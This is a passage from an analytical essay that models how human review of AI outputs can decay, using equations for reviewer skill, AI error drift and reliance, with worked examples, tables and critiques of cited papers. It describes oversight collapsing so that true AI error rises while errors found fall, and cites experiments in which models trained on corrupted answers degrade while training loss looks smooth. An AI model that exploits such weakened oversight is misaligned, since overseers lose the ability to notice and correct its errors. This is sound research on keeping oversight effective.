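Park and colleagues describe dependence as practically irreversible, and state that skill takes about 2,000 time units to recover from zero to 0.5 without AI. Their equation gives about 92 with their values, a learning speed *g* of 0.05 and an ε of 0.01. The figure of 2,000 matches 1/(*g*ε), which assumes that learning stays at its slow initial rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. If forgetting had the same speed of 0.05, a fully reliant person would also take 92 units to fall from full skill to 0.01. Recovery would then be slow, but it would take about as long as the decline, not the centuries that Park and colleagues suggest would follow a decade of delegation.

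In Bauer's equation, skill recovers faster when the AI fails more often, because people have more failures to learn from. With a floor of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.9, a firm that sends everything through review needs about 16 periods to bring skill back to 0.5 if the AI fails on 5% of jobs, and 78 periods if it fails on 1%.

A higher skill floor helps in the population models too. Someone who stops using AI then starts with some skill, so others are more likely to stop too. By the argument used for Lambiotte's model when earnings have little influence, a floor of 0.3 raises the return threshold from 0.29 to 0.50. In Frigerio and colleagues' simplest version, with their values for crowding and random switching, a floor above about 0.73 removes the second stable state. Training that gives every reviewer a basic competence they won't forget might therefore determine whether a team can get stuck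 relying on AI, even if it does little for the team's best reviewers.

None of this settles which equation is right for reviewers, but the simple equation given at the start is the best basis for a worked example of the whole loop. Its floor is explicit, so anyone who thinks reviewers can lose all their skill can set it to zero. Its speeds of learning and forgetting are separate, as Lambiotte's results require. It has no built-in tipping, so if the full model tips, the cause must lie in how reliance and the AI respond. The equation leaves out differences between reviewers and the possibility that they learn mainly from faulty items. Multiplying the practice term by the AI's true error rate, *e*, would account for the second.

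Under this equation, a team can always regain its skill if it is required to check everything for long enough. Starting from a floor of 0.2, skill reaches 0.5 after 0.47/*g* units of time and 0.8 after 1.39/*g*, regardless of how fast the team forgot. The equation does not imply that reviewers will keep checking once the requirement ends, or that the AI will be the same as when they last checked it.

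## Modelling an AI whose errors depend on review

A team that starts checking again after a long break may face a worse AI than the one it stopped checking, because training went on without the team's corrections. To include this, a model needs an equation for true error, *e*. The worked example uses a simple one that comes from no published model:

de/dt = λ[(E − e) − kqe]

Here *E* is the error rate that the AI would drift to if nobody corrected it, and λ is the speed of the drift. The product *qe* is seen error, and *k* is correction strength, which says how fast caught errors improve the AI relative to the drift. If the catch rate *q* stays fixed, true error settles at

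e = E/(1 + kq)

Suppose *E* is 0.5 and *k* is 20, both invented values. With a catch rate of 0.4, the AI settles at 56 errors per 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find 22 of them. If the catch rate falls to 0.18, the AI settles at 109 errors, and reviewers find 20. True error almost doubles while seen error hardly changes, because weaker review also leads the AI to make more errors, which leaves more to find. This is undetected drift, and it involves no tipping threshold. If the catch rate returns to 0.4, the error rate returns to 56 per 1,000.

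### Drift without correction

The term *E* − *e* makes an uncorrected AI worse while its error rate is below *E*. A coding assistant can get worse this way when the software libraries it uses change, when people give it harder tasks, or when it trains on its own uncorrected output. But developers also improve their AI in ways that don't depend on these reviewers, such as building on a better base model. *E* could then be lower than the current error rate, and errors would become rarer even without review.

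If the AI doesn't drift in either direction, only −*kqe* is left in the bracket. Error then falls towards zero at any catch rate above zero, and poor review only slows the improvement.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models an organisation in which review improves both the reviewer and the AI. The organisation handles four cases per period, each with three stages. Every stage has its own AI, which starts with an error rate of 0.4, and its own specialist, who starts with a 0.4 chance of correcting an error when reviewing it. The organisation can review one stage of one case per period. Each review has a 0.25 probability of raising the specialist's chance of correcting an error to the next level (0.65, then 0.9). If the specialist corrects an error, the AI's error rate drops to its next level (0.25, then 0.1) with probability 0.8.

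The chance that a review improves the AI is therefore 0.8 times the error rate times the specialist's skill, which has the same form as *kqe*. It rises from 0.13 at the start to 0.29 once the specialist reaches the top level, so better reviewers train the AI faster. When the AI's error rate then falls to 0.25, the chance drops to 0.18, because fewer errors are left to correct.

In Heydari's model, specialists who review nothing keep their skill, and an AI that nobody reviews stays as accurate as it was. Skill and accuracy can only improve, so the model cannot collapse, whatever its parameters. It is useful for deciding where to send scarce reviewers while both are improving. The best policy is roughly to review the stage with the least accurate AI and, if stages tie, the one with the most skilled specialist. This yields 29.2 completed cases, after discounting and review costs, compared with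 26.3 when the organisation picks stages at random.

The same policy stops all review once every AI has reached an error rate of 0.1, when 27% of cases still contain an error somewhere. That is sensible if skill is permanent, but otherwise the specialists start losing it as soon as reviews stop. Even when reviews are shared equally, each specialist has none in two periods out of three. If the probability of losing a skill level in a period without a review were above one in eight, the losses would outweigh the gains from practice. Giving priority to the most skilled specialist would leave the others with even less practice.

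### What caught and missed errors teach

Using a single value of *k* treats every correction as equally useful. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, give a reason to doubt this. They simulated a system that chooses its own experiments to find the best region of a search space, and examined 19 runs in which it had come to prefer the worse of two regions. Adding ten accurate observations from random places never changed its mistaken ranking. Adding one observation from around the better region corrected the ranking in 13 runs, and adding five such observations corrected it in all 19.

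Unlike the experimenters, reviewers of an AI generally won't know where the better region is. Still, the experiment suggests that even many corrections to the code people like to read may not fix a fault in the code they skip. *k* is at best an average over kinds of error, and it could fall if reviewers narrow what they look at.

The equation so far assumes that the developer trains only on corrections, so that a missed error does no harm. An extra term covers pipelines like Tencent Cloud's, where missed errors also become training examples:

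de/dt = λ[(E − e) − kqe + j(1 − q)e(1 − e)]

Here *j* is how strongly missed errors teach the AI to repeat them, and the factor 1 − *e* keeps the error rate from rising above 1. Without the drift term, error falls to zero if the catch rate is at least *j*/(*j* + *k*). If a missed error does as much harm as a caught one does good, *j* equals *k*, and reviewers have to catch at least half of all errors to eliminate error. With a catch rate of 0.45 the long-run error rate is 0.18, and with 0.4 it is 0.33.

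This is a real threshold, called a **transcritical bifurcation**, where two equilibria meet and swap stability. The error-free equilibrium is stable when the catch rate is above one half, but below that it becomes unstable and the AI moves to an equilibrium with some errors. As the catch rate falls below one half, the long-run error rate rises continuously from zero, with no jump and no hysteresis. Adding back even a little drift turns the sharp corner into a smooth curve, and each fixed catch rate again has exactly one equilibrium. Training on missed errors makes the AI much more sensitive to poor review, but it can't produce two stable states unless the catch rate responds to what the AI does.

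Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on how the balance of good and bad signals affects learning. They trained simulated walking robots by trial and error and, from a certain point in training, reversed each learning signal with a fixed probability. Reversing 30% of signals had no consistent effect, with results ranging from a 21% loss to a 15% gain in performance. Reversing half of them reduced performance by 10% to 84%, and reversing 70% reduced it by 50% to 98%. On average, the good and bad signals cancel when half are reversed, so one would expect a break-even point near there. However, training simulated robots is very different from code review, and these results don't show that *j* equals *k* for a language model.

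Their experiment with a language model is closer to the case of missed errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. For questions that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions, they multiplied the correct answer by 1.25. The training loss, which measures how far the model is from reproducing its training examples, fell from 0.237 to 0.007 and levelled off. Accuracy on those questions fell from 67% to about 6%. On the other questions, where the training answers were correct, it fell only from 77% to about 70%.

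In a second version, the model's own answers influenced whether it next trained on the correct or the wrong solution to a question. Accuracy on the affected questions fell to 13%, and the loss again went down smoothly. In both cases, a developer who watched only the loss would have concluded that training was going well. Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of learning problems, that a constant bias in the training signal leads to a stable but wrong solution, so smooth training is not evidence of stable oversight.

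### Checks that bypass the reviewers

The loop weakens as less of the training signal passes through these reviewers. Software tests, proof checkers (programs that verify every step of a formal proof) and real-world outcomes can correct an AI regardless of how skilled its reviewers are. If such checks find a fraction *z* of all errors, and the same fraction of the errors that reviewers miss, then *q* in the error equation becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*z*.

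With the earlier values and no other checks, the error rate rises ninefold, from 0.056 to 0.5, when a team stops all review. If tests find half of all errors, the rate rises only from 0.033 to 0.045.

That second result depends on the tests finding half of every kind of error. If an uncorrected AI instead makes two kinds of error equally often, and tests find all of one kind and none of the other, the error rate rises from 0.04 to 0.26 when review stops, because nothing else corrects the second kind. A developer who knows only that tests catch half of the errors therefore knows fairly little about how much the error rate depends on the reviewers. The developer needs to know what happens to errors that only a person would have caught, such as code that passes its tests but does the wrong job.

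AI reviewers are another such check, and they also miss some of the same errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into research papers from eight fields. The best combination of reviewing software and language model, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them. Six different models using the same software together found 83.3%. If the models' misses had been independent, their individual scores imply a combined rate of over 99%. Newer models would probably do better, but combining the catch rates of several checks as if they were independent will probably still overestimate how many errors they catch.

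*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) shows how much an outside source of correct answers can matter. The first of its two experiments retrained a simple handwritten-digit classifier for ten rounds on simulated feedback that got worse as the classifier did. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.57. In another version, the classifier looked up known correct labels for similar digits, and accuracy ended at 0.946. No people took part, and the worsening feedback was built into the simulation, so the experiment supports the claim that bad feedback can ruin a classifier but can't show that reviewers' feedback gets worse in this way.

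Adapala's second experiment had the opposite result. Gemma 2B, a small language model, summarised scientific papers and trained on its own summaries for five rounds. Its score for word overlap with reference summaries fell by 3.5% when it trained on all its own summaries, and by 4.2% when it trained on a random selection of them. Adapala reports that the score rose by 6.6% when an automatic filter favoured high-scoring summaries for training.

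The improvement is smaller than it sounds, since Adapala measures it from a dip after the first round. The final score of 0.1746 equals the model's score before any of this training. But two other automatic measures rose slightly, and two people who rated summaries without knowing their source preferred those from the filtered version. The filter seems to have prevented a small decline, at least on a test set of 50 papers.

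How it did so is unclear. Adapala writes that the filter had a small chance of accepting a bad summary, equal to 1 minus the model's recent average score, but with scores around 0.17, that formula would let through about 83% of bad summaries. In any case, the filter judged summaries against reference texts that the model hadn't written, whereas an overworked reviewer who judges an output by how plausible it looks has no such reference.

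The loop is also weaker when the AI learns from many users. If a developer trains on data from a million users, one careless team has almost no effect on the AI, so the team's situation is close to the fixed-AI case. That protection disappears if most users become careless at the same time, which could easily happen when they all use the same assistant and find it equally convincing.

### The delay before retraining

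Cursor can retrain its model within hours, while other developers may take months. This delay can be modelled by replacing *qe* in the equation with its value at an earlier time. The equilibria don't move, because past and present values are the same at equilibrium, but the path to them may be quite different. With a six-month delay, a team can cut its checking in January and see no effect on the AI until July, while its reviewers lose skill. If they return to careful checking in July, the AI continues to learn from the careless months until the following January.

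A long delay can also cause oscillation. With λ at 1 per year, the catch rate still at 0.4 and *k* still at 20, a delay of more than about 11 weeks makes the error rate in the equation swing ever more widely instead of settling. This is partly an artefact, because the equation lets the AI benefit again from corrections to faults it no longer has. Anyone modelling a slow pipeline with strong correction would do better to simulate each release separately.

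Faster retraining isn't always better, though. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of their neighbours and with the output of an AI, which trains on a weighted average of people's beliefs. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of weightings brings people closer to the truth across many social networks. Above a threshold speed, no such range exists, because the AI learns mostly from beliefs it has just influenced.

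Their threshold concerns whether a designer can find a robust weighting, so crossing it doesn't make beliefs collapse. The people in the model also receive no new evidence after the start, whereas a reviewer who independently examines an item adds some. The warning against fast updating therefore applies best to pipelines where reviewers accept most outputs without examining them.

### A reported bifurcation that does not occur

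Among published models, the one by Wu and colleagues comes closest to the whole loop, because human cognition (*H*), data quality (*Q*) and AI capability (*M*) all change. With the relations used in their simulation, the equations are

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dαuM + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fβαuM + r_M

These equations use the paper's notation, so *e* is a constant here and is unrelated to true error. *u* is how much people offload thinking to AI, which corresponds to reliance. The three *r* terms stand for outside help, such as education or data curation, and the other constants are positive. People who offload more have lower cognition, which lowers data quality. More AI use also adds AI-generated content to the data, which lowers both data quality and the capability of the next AI.

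Wu and colleagues state that a high-capability equilibrium becomes unstable in a transcritical bifurcation when *u* passes a critical value. But a transcritical bifurcation requires two equilibria, and these linear equations have only one for each *u* above zero.

The one equilibrium can't lose its stability either. Small disturbances to a linear system grow or shrink at rates given by its eigenvalues, and they die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. One eigenvalue here is −*bu*, which is negative. The other two are the solutions of

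x² + fβαux + edαu = 0

The two solutions have a negative sum, −*fβαu*, and a positive product, *edαu*. If they are real, both must be negative. If they are complex, each has a real part of half the sum, which is also negative. Every disturbance therefore dies out at every level of offloading above zero.

The reported threshold is the steepest point on the graph of data quality. Solving the equations shows that equilibrium data quality is a constant plus another constant divided by *u*. Such a curve falls more and more slowly as *u* increases, so it is always steepest at its left end, and the location of the "threshold" would depend on the smallest *u* plotted.

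Wu and colleagues describe a regime they call co-evolutionary enhancement, in which all three quantities keep growing. For any offloading above zero, this growth is the early part of a slow approach to a distant equilibrium. With *a* and *b* set to 1 and no outside help, human cognition settles at 9 when *u* is 0.1 and at 1 when *u* is 0.5, and it approaches the higher value five times more slowly.

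Wu and colleagues describe their model as minimal and conceptual, and its basic account of offloading and contaminated data may well be right. The model cannot tip because *u* is a number set from outside it. If people offloaded more as the AI improved relative to them, *u* would become a variable, terms such as *uH* would no longer be linear, and the model might have two stable states.

### Similar loops in peer review and shared knowledge

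In academic peer review, the quality of what arrives depends on how well reviewers judge it, although the link runs through authors' decisions instead of training. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, build on an earlier model by Bergstrom and Gross. Authors know how good their papers are and submit them if the chance of acceptance justifies the cost. When the volume of submissions, *S*, exceeds reviewers' capacity, *K*, the variance of the errors in review scores grows from its base level σ₀² to

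σ² = σ₀²[1 + α(S/K − 1)]

where α is the sensitivity to overload. Noisier scores give weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit them, and the overload gets worse. Liu and Tan gradually lower the cost of submitting, as AI writing tools might do. The share of potential authors who submit rises slowly and then, about 70% of the way to full adoption of the tools, jumps to nearly everyone. They identify the jump as a **saddle-node bifurcation**, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and vanish. The shallow lake tips in the same way.

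In their simulations, doubling the number of reviewers doesn't rescue a collapsed system, but roughly halving the base noise does. Adding reviewers removes only the extra noise from overload, while better judgement also discourages weak submissions. In the error equation above, by contrast, doubling the checking share has the same effect on the catch rate as doubling skill.

The reviewers in Liu and Tan's model do not lose skill, however. Their accuracy depends on the current workload and recovers as soon as the workload falls. The recovery test also changes only capacity and precision, so it does not show whether restoring the old cost of submission would undo the collapse, as a test for hysteresis must. The model's parameters do not come from an actual conference, although the pressure from rising submissions is real. Submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from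 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025.

In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) find a related shift in a model that combines occasional thorough checks with frequent superficial judgements. Beyond a certain point, authors gain more from working on what the superficial judgements reward than from getting things right. This can happen while current decisions still look reliable, much like undetected drift.

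Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, apply the idea to a whole community. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An AI that gives good personal advice replaces what they would learn about their own situation, so they make less effort and the shared knowledge shrinks. Effort is also less useful when there is less general knowledge. The model can have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. With a more accurate AI, the community ends up with none from a wider range of starting points, and beyond a certain accuracy the state with plenty disappears.

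They also consider AI-generated data that partly replaces what people used to contribute. The bad state still exists in this case, but some knowledge remains in it. Tests and other outside checks might similarly limit how bad an AI's error rate gets without preventing it from getting stuck in the bad state.

The model has two stable states only if people sharply reduce their effort when good advice becomes available. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) says that summaries of the model often omit this condition. If effort responds only weakly, the collapse doesn't happen. For reviewers of an AI, the corresponding question is how sharply they cut their checking when they find fewer errors.

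## Working out when review holds and when it collapses

Whether the whole loop can tip depends on how reviewers respond to what they find, so a model of it needs a third equation, for the checking share. The worked example here adds that equation to the earlier ones for skill and error. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to a real team, so it can show what creates or removes a threshold but not where any actual team's threshold lies.

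ds/dt = λ(h − s)

de/dt = a(E − e) − cqe

dh/dt = η(v/(v + v₀) − h)

As before, the catch rate *q* is *hs* and the seen error *v* is *qe*. The first line is the simple skill equation with equal learning and forgetting speeds and a skill floor of zero, so skill moves towards the checking share at speed λ. In the second line, the AI's error rate drifts towards *E* at speed *a*, and correcting caught errors lowers it at speed *c*. The correction strength *k* is *c*/*a*.

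The third line is the reliance rule. Reviewers check more when they find many errors and gradually stop checking when they find none. They adjust at speed η, and *v*₀ is the level of seen error at which they would settle on checking half of the outputs. In the example, *E* is 0.30 and *v*₀ is 0.01, so a team has to find 10 errors per 1,000 outputs to settle on checking half of them.

### The long-run states

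At equilibrium, skill equals the checking share, so the catch rate is *h*². A team that halves its checking ends up catching a quarter of the share of errors it used to catch, because its skill halves too. True error settles at *E*/(1 + *kh*²). Putting this into the reliance rule gives

h = Eh²/[(E + v₀k)h² + v₀]

One solution is *h* = 0, where nobody checks anything. Dividing by *h* gives the others:

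(E + v₀k)h² − Eh + v₀ = 0

This quadratic has real solutions only if *E*² is at least 4*v*₀(*E* + *v*₀*k*), which means that *k* can be at most

E(E − 4v₀)/(4v₀²) = 0.30 × 0.26/0.0004 = 195

When *k* is below 195, there are two solutions. At *k* = 20 they are 0.56 and 0.035. The larger one is the working state, which is stable if skill, checking and the AI all change at the same speed. The smaller one is a saddle on the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The state with no checking is stable for every *k*, because a team that has very little skill and checks very little finds too few errors to justify even that much checking.

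| Correction strength, *k* | Checking share | True errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors found per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 68 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 41 | 13 |
| 26 | 0.50 | 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 65 | 2.4 |
| 195 | 0.07 | 161 | 0.7 |
| above 195 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

Up to a *k* of 26, an AI that learns faster from corrections ends up with fewer errors. Beyond that, faster learning leaves it with more, and above 195 it ends up with as many errors as if nobody had corrected it.

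This happens because people find fewer errors as the AI improves, so they have less reason to keep checking. If the team at *k* = 20 kept its skill and went on checking 56% of outputs as *k* rose to 100, the error rate would fall from 4.1% to 0.9%. Instead, the team checks less, loses skill, and catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. It settles at checking 19% of outputs, with an error rate of 6.5%.

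The turning point at 26 follows from the reliance rule. To keep checking a share *h*, reviewers must see an error rate of *v*₀*h*/(1 − *h*). Dividing by the catch rate, *h*², gives the true error this requires:

e = v₀/[h(1 − h)]

This is smallest when *h* is one half, where it equals 4*v*₀, or 4%. No working state in the example has an error rate below 4%, however well the AI learns. A team checks more than half of the outputs because it finds many errors, and a team that checks less than half misses too many.

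A similar collapse occurs in the lake pollution models reviewed by Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024) in *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models*. People in these models choose whether to limit their pollution. When they do, the water gets cleaner, until hardly anyone sees a reason to make the effort. Restraint then collapses and the lake becomes heavily polluted. Farahbakhsh and colleagues caution that this result may come from assuming that people put no value on a lake that is already healthy, a caveat that also matters for models of review.

 

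Park and colleagues also find that a better AI destabilises human skill. They name the effect after the paradox of enrichment in ecology, in which a richer food supply for the prey destabilises both predator and prey populations. In their model people stop practising because the AI outperforms them, whereas in the worked example they stop because they no longer find its mistakes.

### Drift on the way to the threshold

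The table covers all three regimes. The team has stable oversight around *k* = 20. It then goes through undetected drift as *k* rises from 26 to 195, during which true error quadruples while errors found fall from 10 to less than 1 per 1,000. Runaway entrenchment begins above 195.

Drift can also happen when the AI learns no faster than before. If *k* stays at 20 but the queue grows, reviewers need to find more errors before they think checking is worth the time, which the model represents as a rise in *v*₀. As *v*₀ rises from 0.01 to about 0.022, the checking share falls from 0.56 to 0.32 and the catch rate falls from 0.32 to 0.10. True error rises from 4.1% to 10%, but seen error falls from 1.3% to 1.0%, so a manager looking at a chart of errors found would see a modest improvement.

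The working state still exists at this point, and if the queue shrinks again, the team recovers along the same path. When *v*₀ reaches about 0.027, the working state meets the saddle and both vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation like the one in the lake. Just before this happens, true error is 18% and seen error is 0.6%. Afterwards, checking falls to zero and error rises to 30%. Bringing *v*₀ back to 0.01 does not restart review, because the state with no checking is stable at every value of *v*₀.

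### How quickly people adjust

None of the equilibria depend on the speeds λ, *a* and η, but their stability does. Suppose that skill and checking both adjust much faster than the AI does. At any given error rate, people then settle almost immediately at a checking share of

h = [1 + √(1 − 4v₀/e)]/2

or stop checking altogether. The square root exists only while the error rate is at least 4*v*₀, or 4%.

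An uncorrected AI gets 30% of its outputs wrong. Reviewers check 97% of them and find 280 errors per 1,000 outputs. The AI learns from these, its error rate falls, and reviewers check less. When the error rate reaches 4%, they check half of the outputs and find 10 of the 40 errors in every 1,000. At this point, drift pushes the error rate up at a speed proportional to 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, and corrections push it down at a speed proportional to *k* × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01*k*. If *k* is below 26, drift keeps the error rate above 4% and review survives. If *k* is above 26, the error rate falls past 4% and checking collapses.

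The error rate then climbs back towards 30%, and nobody sees it. If *a* is 1 per year, the rate passes 10% after about three months and 20% in less than a year. Over the whole episode, the number of errors found only falls, from 280 to 10 to none.

The limit on *k* is therefore (*E* − 4*v*₀)/*v*₀ = 26 for people who adjust very fast, compared with 195 when everything changes at the same speed. Between these extremes, the limit falls as people adjust faster. If skill and checking change at the same speed, the working state at *k* = 50 becomes unstable when that speed is about 29 times the AI's drift speed, *a*. The threshold is about 11 times *a* at *k* = 100 and about 6 times *a* at *k* = 150.

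Fast changes in checking alone are not enough to make the working state unstable. If skill changes no faster than the AI drifts, the working state is stable for every *k* below 195, even if reviewers adjust their checking instantly. Reviewers who have recently cut their checking still have most of their skill, so they find errors again as soon as errors become more common. At *k* = 100, even with instant changes in checking, skill has to change about six times as fast as the AI drifts before the working state becomes unstable. That seems fast for a general skill such as reading code, but it may be realistic for familiarity with one codebase, which can fade in weeks.

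In models of people and their environment, faster social change can either destabilise the system or stabilise it. According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, when people harvest a resource such as fish or timber, faster social change often leads to overshooting and collapse, because people change their behaviour before the resource has settled. In some lake models, fast social change causes oscillations that end in a polluted state. In another, where the lake itself has strong hysteresis, it stops the oscillations and keeps the water clean. A rule such as "slower people are safer" therefore shouldn't be applied to review without checking the model's other assumptions.

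### Slow change, shocks and change that is too fast

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by a bifurcation, by noise and by the rate at which conditions change. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) adds tipping by a single large shock. A shock pushes the system across a basin boundary in one step, and noise does so through an unlucky run of small steps. Counting these two as one leaves three routes that a review team would experience differently.

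In **slow change**, as with the growing queue, conditions worsen gradually until the working state disappears. The collapse itself can also be slow. If *v*₀ rises to 0.028, just past the threshold, and stays there, the team works for roughly 27 units of time (each 1/*a*) with an error rate near 19% before checking fails. If the AI drifts on a scale of months, that is more than two years. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs, where quick action can still rescue a system that has passed its tipping point but is changing slowly.

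The delay also makes the point of collapse a poor guide to the threshold. Lambiotte steadily raised the benefit of AI in simulations where the true threshold was 0.82. When the benefit rose slowly, most people had switched to AI by the time it reached 0.86. When it rose about 33 times as fast, most people had not switched until it reached 1.11.

**A shock** changes the state of the team while conditions stay the same. Suppose a company replaces its reviewers with novices and tells them that the AI is reliable, so skill and checking drop together. With everything changing at the same speed and *k* at 20, the team recovers as long as both stay above about 0.05, so it can lose nine-tenths of each. The AI gets worse in the meantime, and the novices start to find errors. At *k* = 100 the boundary is nearly the same, about 0.06, but the team starts from only 0.19, so losing 70% of its skill and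 checking is enough to tip it.

A sudden loss of skill alone is much less dangerous. If the *k* = 20 team loses all its skill but initially still checks 56% of outputs, it relearns quickly enough to recover.

**Change that is too fast** can cause a collapse even though a working state exists at every step. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) describes such systems as having a critical rate of change and possibly no critical level. Ashwin and colleagues' simplest example shows how this works. A quantity *x* follows

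dx/dt = (x + p)² − m

where *m* is positive and the parameter *p* rises at a steady rate *r*. For any fixed *p* there is a stable equilibrium, at *x* = −*p* − √*m*, and it moves down as *p* rises. To see whether *x* can keep up, define *y* = *x* + *p*, which measures position relative to the moving equilibrium. Then

dy/dt = y² − m + r

If *r* is less than *m*, the equation has a stable equilibrium, so *x* follows at a constant distance. If *r* is greater than *m*, the right-hand side is always positive and *x* escapes, wherever it starts.

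In the worked example with *k* = 5, the working state remains stable as *v*₀ rises from 0.01 to 0.025. Its checking share falls from 0.82 to 0.61, and its error rate rises from 6.8% to 10.5%. If *a* is 1 per year and the change takes three years, the error rate rises along with *v*₀, and reviewers always find enough errors to keep checking.

Now suppose the same change in *v*₀ happens in a few days, perhaps because a deadline has made everyone's time more valuable. Reviewers who adjust quickly need an error rate of at least 4*v*₀, or 10%, to keep checking, but the AI's is still 6.8%. If skill and checking change 50 times as fast as the AI drifts, which means in about a week, review collapses before the error rate has risen enough to sustain it. If they change 20 times as fast, the checking share dips to about 0.47 and then recovers.

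The line between a shock and a fast change is partly a matter of convention. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) uses "shock" for any abrupt forcing, including a sudden jump in a parameter, and keeps "rate-induced" for changes spread over a finite time. For a review team, the useful distinction is between damage to the team itself and a change in its circumstances. If only the circumstances changed, making the same change more slowly would have avoided the collapse.

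### If checking follows true error

Suppose that an independent audit measures true error and that reviewers respond to the audit instead of their own finds. The rule's target becomes

h = e/(e + v₀)

A higher error rate now leads to more checking, and more checking leads to a lower error rate. The two curves cross once, so there is one equilibrium for every *k*. It is stable however fast skill, checking and the AI change. At *k* = 100, the team checks 52% of outputs and the error rate is 1.1%. When checking follows seen error, the team checks 19% of outputs and the error rate is 6.5%.

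Checking nothing is no longer an equilibrium, because a team that has stopped reviewing learns from the audit that 30% of outputs are wrong and then aims to check 97% of all outputs. There is no hysteresis, and faster learning by the AI always lowers the error rate, from 2.6% at *k* = 20 to 1.1% at *k* = 100 and 0.4% at *k* = 1,000.

Part of this improvement comes from applying the same *v*₀ to a larger quantity. True error is always higher than seen error, so reviewers who respond to true error check more. Setting *v*₀ to 0.031 in the audit rule makes the comparison fairer, because both rules then give the same checking share and the same 4.1% error rate at *k* = 20. When *k* rises to 100, the error rate falls to 1.9% under the audit rule but rises to 6.5% under the original one. The error rates therefore move in opposite directions because of what reviewers respond to, not how much they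 check initially.

Voluntary vaccination poses a similar problem, because people are less willing to get vaccinated when they see little disease. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) reports that if uptake depends on how common the disease is, vaccination cannot eliminate it, however people use that information. Elimination becomes possible only if a baseline share of people, above a threshold, get vaccinated regardless of prevalence. The worked example's 4% limit on the error rate has a similar cause, and a minimum checking rule would serve as the baseline.

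The source of information also affects when people get vaccinated. In the simulations of *Epidemic prevalence information on social networks mediates emergent collective outcomes* (2017), people who responded to infections among their own contacts got vaccinated early in an outbreak, while those who responded to the overall infection rate waited until the disease had reached a large part of the population. An annual audit could be late in the same way.

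The effects of a decline in review are harder to notice than those of a decline in vaccination. The errors that come back are ones that only review would have found, whereas people notice illness even when they aren't looking for disease.

### Which conclusions depend on the reliance rule

The rule in the worked example is a guess about behaviour, so it's useful to check which results hold under other rules. If people don't respond at all, *h* stays fixed and there is only one equilibrium, with no tipping. Wu and colleagues report a tipping threshold with reliance held fixed, but their simulated equations also have only one equilibrium at each level of reliance above zero. Other rules lie between no response and the original rule.

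Reviewers may respond more or less sharply to what they find. Raising *v* and *v*₀ to a power *n* in the rule covers both cases and makes the target *v*ⁿ/(*v*ⁿ + *v*₀ⁿ). With *n* = 2, reviewers react strongly to small changes near *v*₀ but largely ignore them when they find very few or very many errors, and the working state disappears at a *k* of 36 instead of 195. With *n* = ½, they react more gently and the collapse no longer occurs.

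The original rule uses errors found as a share of all outputs, which a dashboard might show, but reviewers may instead pay attention to the share of checked items in which they find a fault. For example, a reviewer who opens ten of a hundred items and finds a fault in three is likely to notice the three in ten. This share is *se*, so the target becomes *se*/(*se* + *v*₀).

| What the checking share responds to | True error at *k* = 20 | True error at *k* = 100 | Can review collapse for good? |
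|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, original rule | 4.1% | 6.5% | yes, and always above *k* = 195 |
| Errors found, sharper response (*n* = 2) | 3.3% | 30% | yes, and always above *k* = 36 |
| Errors found, gentler response (*n* = ½) | 4.5% | 2.3% | no |
| Errors found per item checked | 3.0% | 1.7% | no |
| True error from an audit | 2.6% | 1.1% | no |

Dividing the number of errors found by the number of items checked removes the collapse, even though the result still understates true error whenever reviewers miss faults. Under the original rule, a team that halves its checking finds fewer errors and concludes that the AI has improved. Under the per-item rule, only a loss of reviewer skill can create that false impression, and this feedback is too weak to stop review on its own. The worst outcomes in the worked example therefore depend on the mistake of judging an AI by the number of errors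 found without accounting for how much was checked.

They also depend on the skill floor being zero. With a floor of *f*, reviewers who have almost stopped checking still find a share *f* of the faults in the few items they open. If the AI's error rate has risen to *E*, this draws them back into checking whenever *fE* is greater than *v*₀. In the example, that requires a floor above 0.01/0.30, or about 0.033, which means finding one fault in thirty. With a floor of 0.2, the example has a single working state for every *k*. Its error rate is 3.4% at *k* = 100 and approaches 5% for an AI that learns extremely fast.

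Even with a floor, review can repeatedly lapse and restart if people adjust much faster than the AI. In that case, a team with a floor of 0.2 and a *k* of 100 stops checking when the error rate falls to about 3.2% and starts again some time after the rate has climbed past 5%.

Two stable states also appear in models with quite different reliance rules. People compare their own performance with the AI's in Huang and Vishnoi's model, and copy others who earn more in the model by Frigerio and colleagues. When Lambiotte let people copy only those who earn more than they do, the range of AI benefits with two stable states narrowed from 0.24 to 0.20. The possibility of tipping is thus fairly robust across models in which reliance reinforces itself. The numerical thresholds are not robust, nor is the claim that a faster-learning AI is worse, which holds only if people judge the AI by what they happen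 to find.

### Corrections that bypass the reviewers

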